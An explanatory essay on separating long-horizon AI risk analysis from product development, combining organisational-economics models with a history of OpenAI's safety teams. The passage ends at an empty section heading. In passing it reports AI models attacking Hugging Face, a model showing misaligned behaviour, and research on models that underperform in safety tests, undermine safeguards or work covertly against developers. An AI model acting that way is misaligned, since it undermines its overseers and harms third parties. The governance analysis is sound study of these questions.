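# Separating long-horizon risk analysis from product development at AI companies

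## What long-horizon risk analysis is and where it can sit in a company

Long-horizon risk analysis forecasts the capabilities, threats and social effects of AI models that a company has not yet built or released. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, employ some people to do this work and others to get models to paying customers. The interests of the two groups can conflict. For example, a forecaster may conclude that next year's model needs defences that nobody has built, when the product staff already have a launch in mind. Companies can choose how far to separate the two groups, and OpenAI has done so in several ways since 2023.

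An early piece of official guidance, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, described a way of managing risk in which companies prepare for more dangerous models before those models exist. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of forecasting risks and writing regular reports so that the company could plan ahead.

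### What the analysts produce

One product is the capability forecast, an estimate of what coming models will be able to do. OpenAI made one about hacking in late 2025. It had tested its models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into deliberately weakened software to find a hidden string of text. The models' success rate rose from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. OpenAI warned that future models could reach a "high" level of cyber capability and began planning defences on that assumption. Two results three months apart are weak evidence of a trend, but the warning proved right. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a new model, Astra, at "Critical", the level above high.

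Those levels come from threat models. A threat model describes who could use a given ability to do what harm, how they would do it, and how much of that ability it would take. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which updates the 2023 version, sets levels for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology and chemistry, a model is at the High level if it gives meaningful help to novices, people with only basic technical training, in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It is at the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can carry out the whole production cycle through laboratory equipment without a human.

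A danger must meet five criteria to be included among those three areas. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could do it at that scale or cost without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that fail a criterion but still worry the company go on a second list, for research. One is a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. This list is the most speculative part of the work because the analysts are still working out the threat models and how to measure the abilities involved.

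The five tests exclude some harms. A harm that builds slowly, such as a steady loss of entry-level jobs, would have trouble passing the last test, and OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. Studies of economic and social effects therefore tend to need a place outside the framework. Anthropic has one team that studies how people use AI in the real world and another that tracks its effect on jobs and the wider economy. Some of this work measures present effects, but some looks much further ahead. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, joined the company to lead work on how AI far more powerful than today's could reshape economic activity.

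The last product, a plan for safeguards, is the one that most directly requires work from other people. If a company discovers in launch week that its model can help a novice make a pathogen, it has to train other models to spot dangerous requests, hire people to investigate the users behind them, set up identity checks and tighten security around the model itself, and it can't do all that before launch. OpenAI's rule is to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. OpenAI has cited biology as an example. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and extra security controls.

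### How it differs from testing and from alignment research

Testing a finished model shows only what that model can do now, while forecasters have to work before there is a model to test. At OpenAI, staff run automated evaluations with pass marks set in advance. If the results leave doubt, they may add slower studies with outside experts or in a laboratory.

In practice the jobs overlap. A threat model determines what the testers measure, and under the *Preparedness Framework* a forecast can lead OpenAI to test a model partway through its development. Each round of scores gives the forecaster another data point. Interpreting a test result also takes a little forecasting, because people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of a model after its release. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as a lower bound.

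Tests also tend to cover failures that someone has already imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff began limited use of a model built to work on one task for a long time and ran into failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. ("Long-horizon" in the title refers to the length of the task, not to forecasting.) OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited use. Long-horizon risk analysis is partly an attempt to anticipate such failures before anyone encounters them, though this episode doesn't show that a forecaster would have anticipated these.

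Alignment research is the attempt to make models reliably do what their developers and users intend. When OpenAI (2025) described its safety staff for a summit in Paris, it listed separately the Preparedness team, which forecasts and quantifies dangerous capabilities, the alignment researchers, and the staff who enforce its usage policies. Risk analysis and alignment research are harder to separate when the model itself is the threat. OpenAI's research list includes models that underperform in safety tests and models that undermine the safeguards placed on them. Estimating when a model could do this is risk analysis, and finding a training method that prevents it is alignment research, but both need much the same expertise. One manager can also be responsible for both. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, who took charge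 of safety systems at OpenAI in 2024, covered model alignment as well as the evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

### Safety frameworks and release decisions

A safety framework, such as the *Preparedness Framework*, is a company's published set of rules tying the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it must have. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found several recurring features: conditions for halting development, a commitment to test models' full capabilities, a timetable for the tests, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

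These documents began as voluntary promises and have since acquired some legal weight. OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet a Californian law on advanced AI and a European Union code of practice. It covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an analyst at OpenAI works with two definitions of catastrophe that differ by a couple of orders of magnitude. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company said in August 2026 that it would revise the older *Preparedness Framework*, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. Some of the 2025 clauses may therefore be changed or dropped.

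A release decision is a decision about whether and how to offer a model to users. A company can approve or refuse the release, ask for more tests, add safeguards or offer the model on narrower terms. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders who review the evidence on risk. OpenAI's stated rule is not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. Someone still has to judge what is acceptable, and delay can help competitors. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said in a November 2026 essay that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

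The decision to use a model inside the company, called internal deployment, is separate from the decision to launch it and usually comes earlier. For the most dangerous models, it matters at least as much. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to sell it, so a risk analysis timed for the launch meeting would come too late for such a model.

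### Five dimensions of separation

Separation is the degree to which the analysts differ from product staff in reporting line, budget, rewards, information and decision rights. People usually argue about the reporting line, because it is the one shown on an organisation chart. The reporting line determines who directs the analysts' work and who assesses them. Budget concerns who grants them staff and computing power. Rewards are what they stand to gain or lose in pay, promotion and the value of any shares they hold. Information means the unreleased models, test results and launch plans they may see. Decision rights determine whether they may only advise on product decisions or may also approve, delay, veto or reverse them.

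Most teams are separate on some of these and merged on others. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs to no single product team, but the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, pays for the safeguards it recommends, and can make decisions without it. Formally, the group can form its own view, but it depends for nearly everything else on the executive who is also responsible for the company's products.

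A right to delay work can also sit inside the research organisation. Mia Glaese holds a post at OpenAI that combines research and safety. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that in August 2026, when the company was tightening security, she said staff could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

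Rewards are the easiest dimension to overlook. Analysts could have their own director, their own budget and full access to unreleased models and still hold shares that rise in value when a launch goes well, and changing the reporting structure would not remove that incentive.

### Four places to put the analysts

The placement closest to development is inside research or product. OpenAI's December 2025 job listing for a head of preparedness put the post in its Safety Systems organisation, working across research, policy and product teams, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In July 2026 the company moved its safety teams into research, under Glaese. Analysts in this position sit near the people who train the models and hear early what is coming, but both groups report to the same boss.

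A company can instead set up a separate unit under the chief executive, led by someone who runs no product. The Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic formed from three of its research teams under co-founder Jack Clark, is close to this model, although the company's announcement did not say whom Clark reports to. Although the unit is organisationally separate, its staff keep access to information that only the builders of advanced models have.

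A unit answering to the board would bypass the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board is a partial present-day example. It oversees the company's safety decisions and can review them and require reports from management, and the board can reverse them. But the SSC is a committee of directors. The published rules don't provide it with its own forecasting staff, and it relies on the managers whose decisions it reviews for much of its information.

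The most distant placement is a body outside the company, though its staff can still have access to internal information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would work with access to the company's internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that this access includes unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Their task is to find out whether existing models work covertly against their developers, which is closer to testing than to the forecasting involved in long-horizon risk analysis.

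### Capture and isolation

Placement matters because risk analysis can fail in two ways. The first is capture, in which analysts shift their conclusions towards what the product side wants to hear. They can do this without lying outright, by setting a threshold slightly higher, pushing a forecast back by six months, or reading an ambiguous test as a pass. The second is isolation, in which analysts remain candid and accurate but their reports don't affect decisions, such as whether to launch a product.

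Both worries came up in the summer of 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said that its leads for biological and cyber risks, among others, reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) objected that under the new arrangement, senior people within the teams shipping a dangerous model would be the ones to judge it, which would create the conditions for capture. It also conceded that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are "filed rather than acted on", which is the worry about isolation.

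Outsiders can't easily tell either failure from good management. If a company launches a product after a mild risk report, the analysts may have been captured, or the risk may have been low. If it launches after a stern report, the analysts may have had no influence, or the executives may have weighed the warning and had good reasons to disagree. To know which happened, outsiders would need the drafts, the dissents and the reasons for the decision, which companies seldom publish.

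## Why distance can protect analysis and why it can silence it

Four results in the economics of organisations help explain how capture and isolation can arise among competent people who break no rules. Two support keeping risk analysts apart from product staff, and the other two show how distance can leave the analysts without influence. All four were published between 1982 and 1999 and describe employees, advisers and managers in general. Applying any of them to AI companies is an inference, and a particular company may not meet the assumptions it rests on.

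### Launches are easier to reward than forecasts

People who are rewarded for one part of a job tend to spend less time on the parts that aren't rewarded. A manager can easily reward a launch because it has a date, a number of users and revenue. A forecast about a model two years away is much harder to assess. Nobody yet knows whether it is right, and if it leads the company to build good defences, the predicted harm may never happen. A team that does both jobs but earns its bonuses from launches may neglect forecasting without anyone deciding to.

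*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, an employee divides attention between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The best bonus rate for that task is B₁ − sB₂, scaled down for the noise in the measurement and the employee's dislike of risk. B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and s is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces.

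Suppose an extra hour on launches is worth 10 to an AI company, an extra hour of forecasting is worth 20, and each extra hour on launches displaces half an hour of forecasting. The net value of an extra hour on launches is then 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, so the company does best to pay no launch bonus, however accurately it can measure launches. Staff on a flat salary still do some work in this model, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their jobs up to a point.

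An employer with two employees can also give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the hardest, with weak ones. This is the best economic argument for a separate analysis team, because product staff can keep their launch bonuses when they have no forecasts to neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested in a footnote that the way firms organise research and development might be an example of this division. But the benefit comes from separating the rewards, so it shrinks if the analysts still hold company shares.

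A company could also keep the teams merged and restrict what people work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by limiting the activities that compete with it, so a manager could bar analysts from launch work in weeks when a forecast is due.

The argument weakens if the two jobs help each other. Someone who has just spent a month testing a model for launch may find it easier to forecast what the next one will do. Then s is negative, and a launch bonus would encourage forecasting too. Whether to separate the teams therefore depends partly on whether the knowledge forecasters gain from launch work makes up for the time it takes, and the answer could differ between biology and cybersecurity. Holmstrom and Milgrom also admitted that their two-employee model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks, since a factory can't ask one worker to be fast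 and another to be careful with the same part.

### Two advocates can find more than one neutral analyst

An analyst who must look for reasons both to launch a model and to hold it back has a weak motive to look hard for both, because the findings may cancel out and leave the analyst with nothing to show for the work. Two people with opposed mandates don't have this problem, because each has a reason to keep looking.

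This is the central idea of *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). Dewatripont and Tirole consider investigators whose rewards depend on the resulting decision, since an employer often can't judge the information itself. For example, a company might plan a limited launch by default. It would withhold the model if it found only evidence of danger, launch widely if it found only evidence of safety, and keep the default if it found both. There are two searches, one for each kind of evidence, and each has a 40 percent chance of success. If a single analyst earns a bonus whenever the company departs from the default, doing the second search raises her chance of a bonus by only 8 points, from 40 to 48 percent. If each search had a 50 percent chance of success, she would gain nothing from the second one. If two advocates instead do one search each, and each earns a bonus only when the decision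 goes her way, searching raises her chance from zero to 24 percent in the 40 percent case.

The result doesn't seem to depend entirely on paying agents based on the decision reached. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, considered contracts that can reward agents for the information they provide and still found partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

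Product staff at an AI company already argue for launching, because they have targets to meet and customers waiting. One view is that a separate risk team should therefore make the case against launching, and that it would be less useful if asked for a balanced view. But advocates have a motive to hide whatever hurts their side, and this method works badly if one side has ten times the staff and computing power of the other.

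Someone also has to judge between the risk team and the product team. In *Lecture 4*, a set of notes on advice, Wolitzky (2024) describes how a decision-maker can keep two well-informed advisers honest by responding to any disagreement with an action both dislike. He warns that such an action may not exist in practice. Delay, which seems the natural candidate at an AI company, would punish only the product team, and the risk team might welcome it.

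### Distant preferences make for vague messages

If an executive knows that an analyst is more cautious than she is, she will discount his warnings. He will expect this and exaggerate, and she will expect that too. His exact estimates then become meaningless to her, and he can convey only rough categories of risk. If their difference in caution is large enough, she can't rely on even those, and she learns nothing from him.

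Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved a general version of this. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, works through the usual textbook case for business students. An adviser knows a number θ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker doesn't know θ and chooses an action y after hearing the adviser's message. Her loss is (y − θ)², so she wants y to equal θ. The adviser's loss is (y − θ − b)², so he wants y to equal θ + b. Jiang suggests a chief executive and a regional manager as an example.

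At an AI company, θ could be the amount of precaution the executive would choose if she knew everything the analyst knows, from none to indefinite delay. Then b is the extra precaution the analyst would want given the same facts. Because b measures a difference in preferences, it can be large even between two people who are close on the organisation chart. Moving a team changes b only if the move changes who takes the job, what they earn or whose approval they care about.

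The analyst won't stay completely honest if the executive believes every number. If b is 0.2 and he finds that θ is 0.4, he will report 0.6 and get what he wants. At most, he can credibly say which of several intervals θ lies in. When θ is at the boundary between two intervals, he must be equally happy to send either message, which happens only if each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. When N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1, the lowest has length (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N. That length must be positive, so the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

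| b | The test for N | Messages | Intervals for θ | Executive's action | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 for N = 3, 1.2 for N = 4 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 for N = 2, 2.4 for N = 3 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 for N = 2 | 1 | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The middle row is easy to check. An analyst who finds that θ is exactly 0.1 wants an action of 0.3. The two available actions, 0.05 and 0.55, are both 0.25 away, so either message suits him equally. Communication stops entirely once b reaches 0.25. The table's figures are upper limits on communication because, as Wolitzky notes, there is always another equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores every message and the analyst has no reason to say anything useful.

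The intervals get wider in the direction that the adviser favours. With b at 0.2, the executive learns more from a cautious analyst's reassurance, which places the risk in the bottom tenth of the range, than from his warning, which places it anywhere in the rest. If the analyst leans towards launching, his warnings are more precise than his reassurances. Jiang describes a related result by Morgan and Stocken about stock recommendations, in which investors who are unsure whether an analyst's interests match their own can believe his bad news but not his good news. Outsiders are in a similar position to these investors when they read a reassuring report from a team inside a product organisation.

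The analyst loses too. His expected loss is the executive's plus b², so he would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

A company should not simply make b as small as possible, because success in the model means getting what the executive wants. If she gives too little weight to public harm, an analyst who shares her outlook will communicate with her perfectly but do nothing to correct that error. A small b can therefore be a sign that the analyst has been captured.

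### Frequent overruling discourages investigation

The right to make a decision is worth little to someone who doesn't know enough to use it. A busy executive will often approve whatever her best-informed subordinate recommends. If she regularly looks into matters herself and overrules him, he has less reason to investigate.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which project is best. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his proposal, provided that their interests overlap enough. His work therefore affects the outcome only when hers has failed. For example, if an executive can decide from her own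 knowledge in 20 percent of cases, an analyst can influence the other 80 percent. If her share rises to 70 percent, he can influence only 30 percent, and he gets less return on each hour he spends investigating.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is only advisory, but it would have real authority whenever the chief executive lacked the time or knowledge to question its advice. Conversely, a risk team could hold a formal veto but seldom use it because product staff control the information it would need.

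Aghion and Tirole's model implies that analysts would investigate more if they had formal authority over some decisions, such as the right to delay a launch, but the executive would lose control when they disagreed with her. Deimen and Szalay (2017) found a reason for her to keep that authority. An expert with the power to decide gathers the information he needs to make the choice he prefers. In some problems, an expert who can only advise gathers information that is equally useful to both sides, because the decision-maker would discount anything else. An analyst with a veto might spend his year on the danger that interests him most, while one who must persuade an executive has to study dangers she can act on.

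An executive's own expertise can also make an adviser's messages less informative. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that this can happen when the decision-maker has access to private information. Teaching executives more about risk may therefore not be enough to solve the problem of isolation.

The loss may be invisible from outside. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) studied an adviser who chooses what to learn before she speaks, and found that she doesn't gather information she would later want to withhold. If analysts behave this way, an inquiry that searches a company's files for buried warnings may find none, because nobody ran the studies that would have produced them.

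### What the models leave out

The biggest omission from Crawford and Sobel's model is evidence. Their adviser can only send messages, which economists call cheap talk because he can send any message whether or not it is true. Analysts at AI companies also have test results. An analyst whose bias, b, is 0.3 can't convey anything by describing the danger, but he can show the executive a model breaking into a computer network, and she doesn't have to trust him to believe what she sees.

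Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. In these models, if an executive knows that someone ran a test and nobody will show her the result, she can assume that it was unfavourable, which gives people a reason to disclose all but the worst results. She can't draw that conclusion if she doesn't know which tests took place, so a complete record of them would be useful even if she seldom read it.

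A biased person can also persuade by choosing the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction but must report the full outcome of his investigation. The judge initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that wins the prosecutor the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who aren't, and the judge convicts all 60, even though the prosecutor has not lied and the judge has reasoned correctly. A product team could do much the same by designing a safety test that every safe model and some dangerous ones pass. Setting the pass mark in advance helps less if the team that wants to launch sets it.

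Evidence helps long-horizon analysts less than it helps testers, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Analysts can show a trend, demonstrate a weaker version of the danger or point to past forecasts that came true. The rest is judgement, and the executive has to decide how far to trust it. Forecasting is therefore closer to cheap talk than release testing is, and differences in preference between analysts and executives should do more damage in forecasting.

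People may still believe comparisons from an adviser they distrust. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two goods earns the same from selling either. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, executives who ignore a risk team's pleas for more caution might still believe the team about which of two dangers deserves the next month's work.

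The simple versions of these models also leave out repeated dealings between analysts and executives. An analyst who exaggerates this year has to work with the same executive next year, and an analyst whom the executive ignores can resign and explain why in public.

### What one should observe

The four arguments lead to different expectations about merged and separate teams.

| Argument | Merged team | Separate team |
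|---|---|---|
| Measurable rewards | Forecasts arrive late or shrink as a launch approaches, and analysts move to launch work | Forecasts keep to their timetable, provided that analysts gain nothing from launches |
| Opposed advocates | One agreed assessment, with few recorded objections | Two documented cases, with more evidence on each side |
| Distant preferences | Detailed assessments that executives accept, if both share an outlook | Broad ratings, with executives trusting reassurance more than warnings, if the analysts are more cautious |
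| Real authority | Fewer new investigations wherever managers often overrule analysts | The same, unless the analysts hold decision rights of their own |

Timing can help distinguish the explanations. If rewards are the problem, analysis should decline before each launch and recover afterwards. If overruling is the problem, analysis should decline after decisions that went against the analysts, and stay low. If distant preferences are the problem, the reports should shift from numbers to categories, even if the team publishes as often as before. Banks may offer more cases to check than AI companies do, because their risk officers have long worked alongside people who earn money from taking risks.

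Once we consider the evidence a separate team can offer, we should expect it to have the most influence over questions it can settle with a test and the least over forecasts. This prediction doesn't follow from any of the four models alone. An outsider might see the team delay a launch because of a bad test result and conclude that the company listens to its analysts, even though their warnings about the AI model after next change nothing.

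## OpenAI: teams created, dissolved and merged into research

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that dealt with the risks of future AI. In July 2026 it moved its remaining safety teams into its research organisation and, by one account, broke up a fourth team, Preparedness. Several former employees have said the company was turning from research towards products. OpenAI's executives have answered that safety staff do more good when they work beside the people who train the models.

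### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with the alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Most of the team's work was alignment research rather than forecasting, but it concerned systems that nobody had built.

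The team lasted ten months. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI merged the remaining members into its wider research effort (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote on X that safety had lost out to new products, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. His complaint was about the whole company's priorities, so moving his team elsewhere within the company wouldn't have resolved it.

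The chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, argued in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* (2024) that there is no proven playbook for reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They wrote that the company needs a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities" because nobody can imagine every scenario in advance. They promised to continue safety research on different timescales and to accept release delays if the models weren't yet safe enough. OpenAI's executives have defended later reorganisations on similar grounds.

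Less than ten days after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced the board committee that became today's Safety and Security Committee, and gave it 90 days to draw up recommendations. OpenAI also disclosed that it was training its next flagship model. The committee couldn't replace Superalignment because its directors reviewed safety decisions and didn't do research.

Staff doing this kind of work had already been leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were left. He described people "individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. He was no longer at the company when he gave these figures, which cover more than one team. If they are roughly right, the company lost nearly half of these staff within a few months, and a list of closed teams would understate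 the loss.

### AGI Readiness, to October 2024

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI, including through research on the economy. Its work was closer to long-horizon risk analysis than Superalignment's was. The team ended when Brundage resigned.

Brundage left OpenAI partly because the company limited what he could publish. In his account of leaving, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he distinguished it from the question of whether the companies and the world were on track to be ready in time. If he was right about the leaders, they closed the team even though they agreed with its bleakest conclusion.

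Fortune (2024) reported that the economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, but that Brundage didn't specify where the other staff were going. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said members could look for other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She recalled hearing at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close too, but it had already closed in May of that year.

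Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in the same case that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a report from the trial. His testimony is compatible with Campbell's, because a company can reassign most of a team and still drop some of the questions its members were studying.

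### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist, September 2024 to July 2026

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, a month before AGI Readiness ended, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. The team had seven members when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which described its purpose as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) quoted a more technical description from the company, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Neither description emphasizes forecasting, so the closure may be less relevant to long-horizon analysis than the team's name suggests.

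OpenAI confirmed that it had given the members other roles. Achiam became chief futurist and said he would study how the world would change in response to AI. His job had the longest time horizon of any in this history, but it was a post for one person. In early July 2026, after five months in the post and nine years of safety research at the company, he told colleagues he was leaving.

Mission Alignment started four months after Superalignment ended, and a team of seven with a broad remit could not have taken over a large technical research programme. Gizmodo therefore oversimplified when it called Mission Alignment the apparent successor to Superalignment.

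### The merger of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure to staff in the same week as Achiam. Zeff, who broke the story in WIRED, had seen a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice-president of research and the head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

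Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. The title is a little unfair to Glaese, who came to the job from alignment. But Chen is responsible for all research, so disagreements between safety staff and the people training a model now go to executives responsible for both groups.

OpenAI merged its safety staff into research, and Brockman continued to run the product teams separately, so the merger didn't formally put safety staff under the people who sell ChatGPT. Whether this protects them depends on how much commercial pressure reaches the researchers, and Chen's memo suggests that considerable pressure does. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, which had made safety work harder to coordinate than ever.

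The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the merger, because WIRED reported the merger on 10 July and OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. But OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6 that week and acknowledged that the model showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. The company therefore knew of at least one new safety problem when it changed the reporting lines.

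### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team did more long-horizon risk analysis than any of the others, since its job was to forecast dangerous capabilities and plan for them, but it had trouble keeping a leader. OpenAI reassigned its first head, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024 and gave his duties to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Weng then left the company, and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting. By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the post at $550,000 plus shares, and in early 2026 it gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro.

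Sandhini Agarwal had meanwhile become responsible for some of the related decisions. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said she was leading the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases, and deciding which safeguards the company needed. She left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Heidecke and Achiam left the same month.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company called this streamlining ahead of a public share offering. OpenAI then told several news outlets that it had not disbanded the team, and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

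Engadget, which had repeated the story, apologised for inaccurate information. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), it reported that, as it understood the situation, Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness but nothing else about the team had changed. The Next Web, which had also repeated the story, kept its article online with an update above it, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

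OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior people who are each responsible for one field of risk. OpenAI has named the executive above them, and the Financial Times didn't claim that the work had stopped. If Engadget is right, the team also no longer has a head, only months after OpenAI filled the post, which had lacked a permanent holder.

The two accounts disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists and how much changed in July. Both could be partly true, because a company can keep a team's name while its members work in three different groups and seldom meet. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know three things that OpenAI's short denial didn't cover: how many people the team has, who manages them day to day below Jain, and whether anyone other than Jain is responsible for comparing one field with another.

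The three fields in the denial are the ones the *Preparedness Framework* tracks. The dangers on the framework's research list depend most on forecasting. OpenAI named no leader for them, though it may well have people working on them.

### OpenAI's case for integration

Chen told WIRED that integrating safety with the development of advanced models would give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Brockman similarly said in August, when the Preparedness story was reported, that more capable models needed more robust safeguards and that the new structure would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together, according to Calcalistech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

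There are good reasons to merge these teams into research. When a company trains models quickly, the models have to wait for a central team to review each one. That team also learns about a new training method only after the researchers have chosen it, when it is hard to change. Risk analysts inside the research group hear about the method while it is still a proposal. They can also study unfinished models, which are the best evidence available about what the next ones will do.

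Many remedies also require changes to training. If analysts find that a model has started to hide its intentions, a separate risk team can only ask the researchers to train it differently. Glaese is in charge of both groups, so she can order the change. She can also stop work until training runs meet security requirements, a stronger power than most separate risk teams have.

Integration may also change how other staff behave. A researcher can leave safety to a separate department, and may even come to see its staff as opponents. If safety is part of her own job, she has a reason to report odd behaviour in a model as soon as she notices it. The roughly 200 safety staff Kolter described in May 2026 can't watch every experiment, so they depend on colleagues to report such behaviour.

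In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI rejects working backwards from hypothetical end states and favours small steps, with tests before and after each release. It accepts that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. On this view, a separate team of forecasters risks spending years on dangers that never appear while missing present ones. In the episode described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, staff found unexpected failures only by using a model, which fits this argument well.

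### The critics' case

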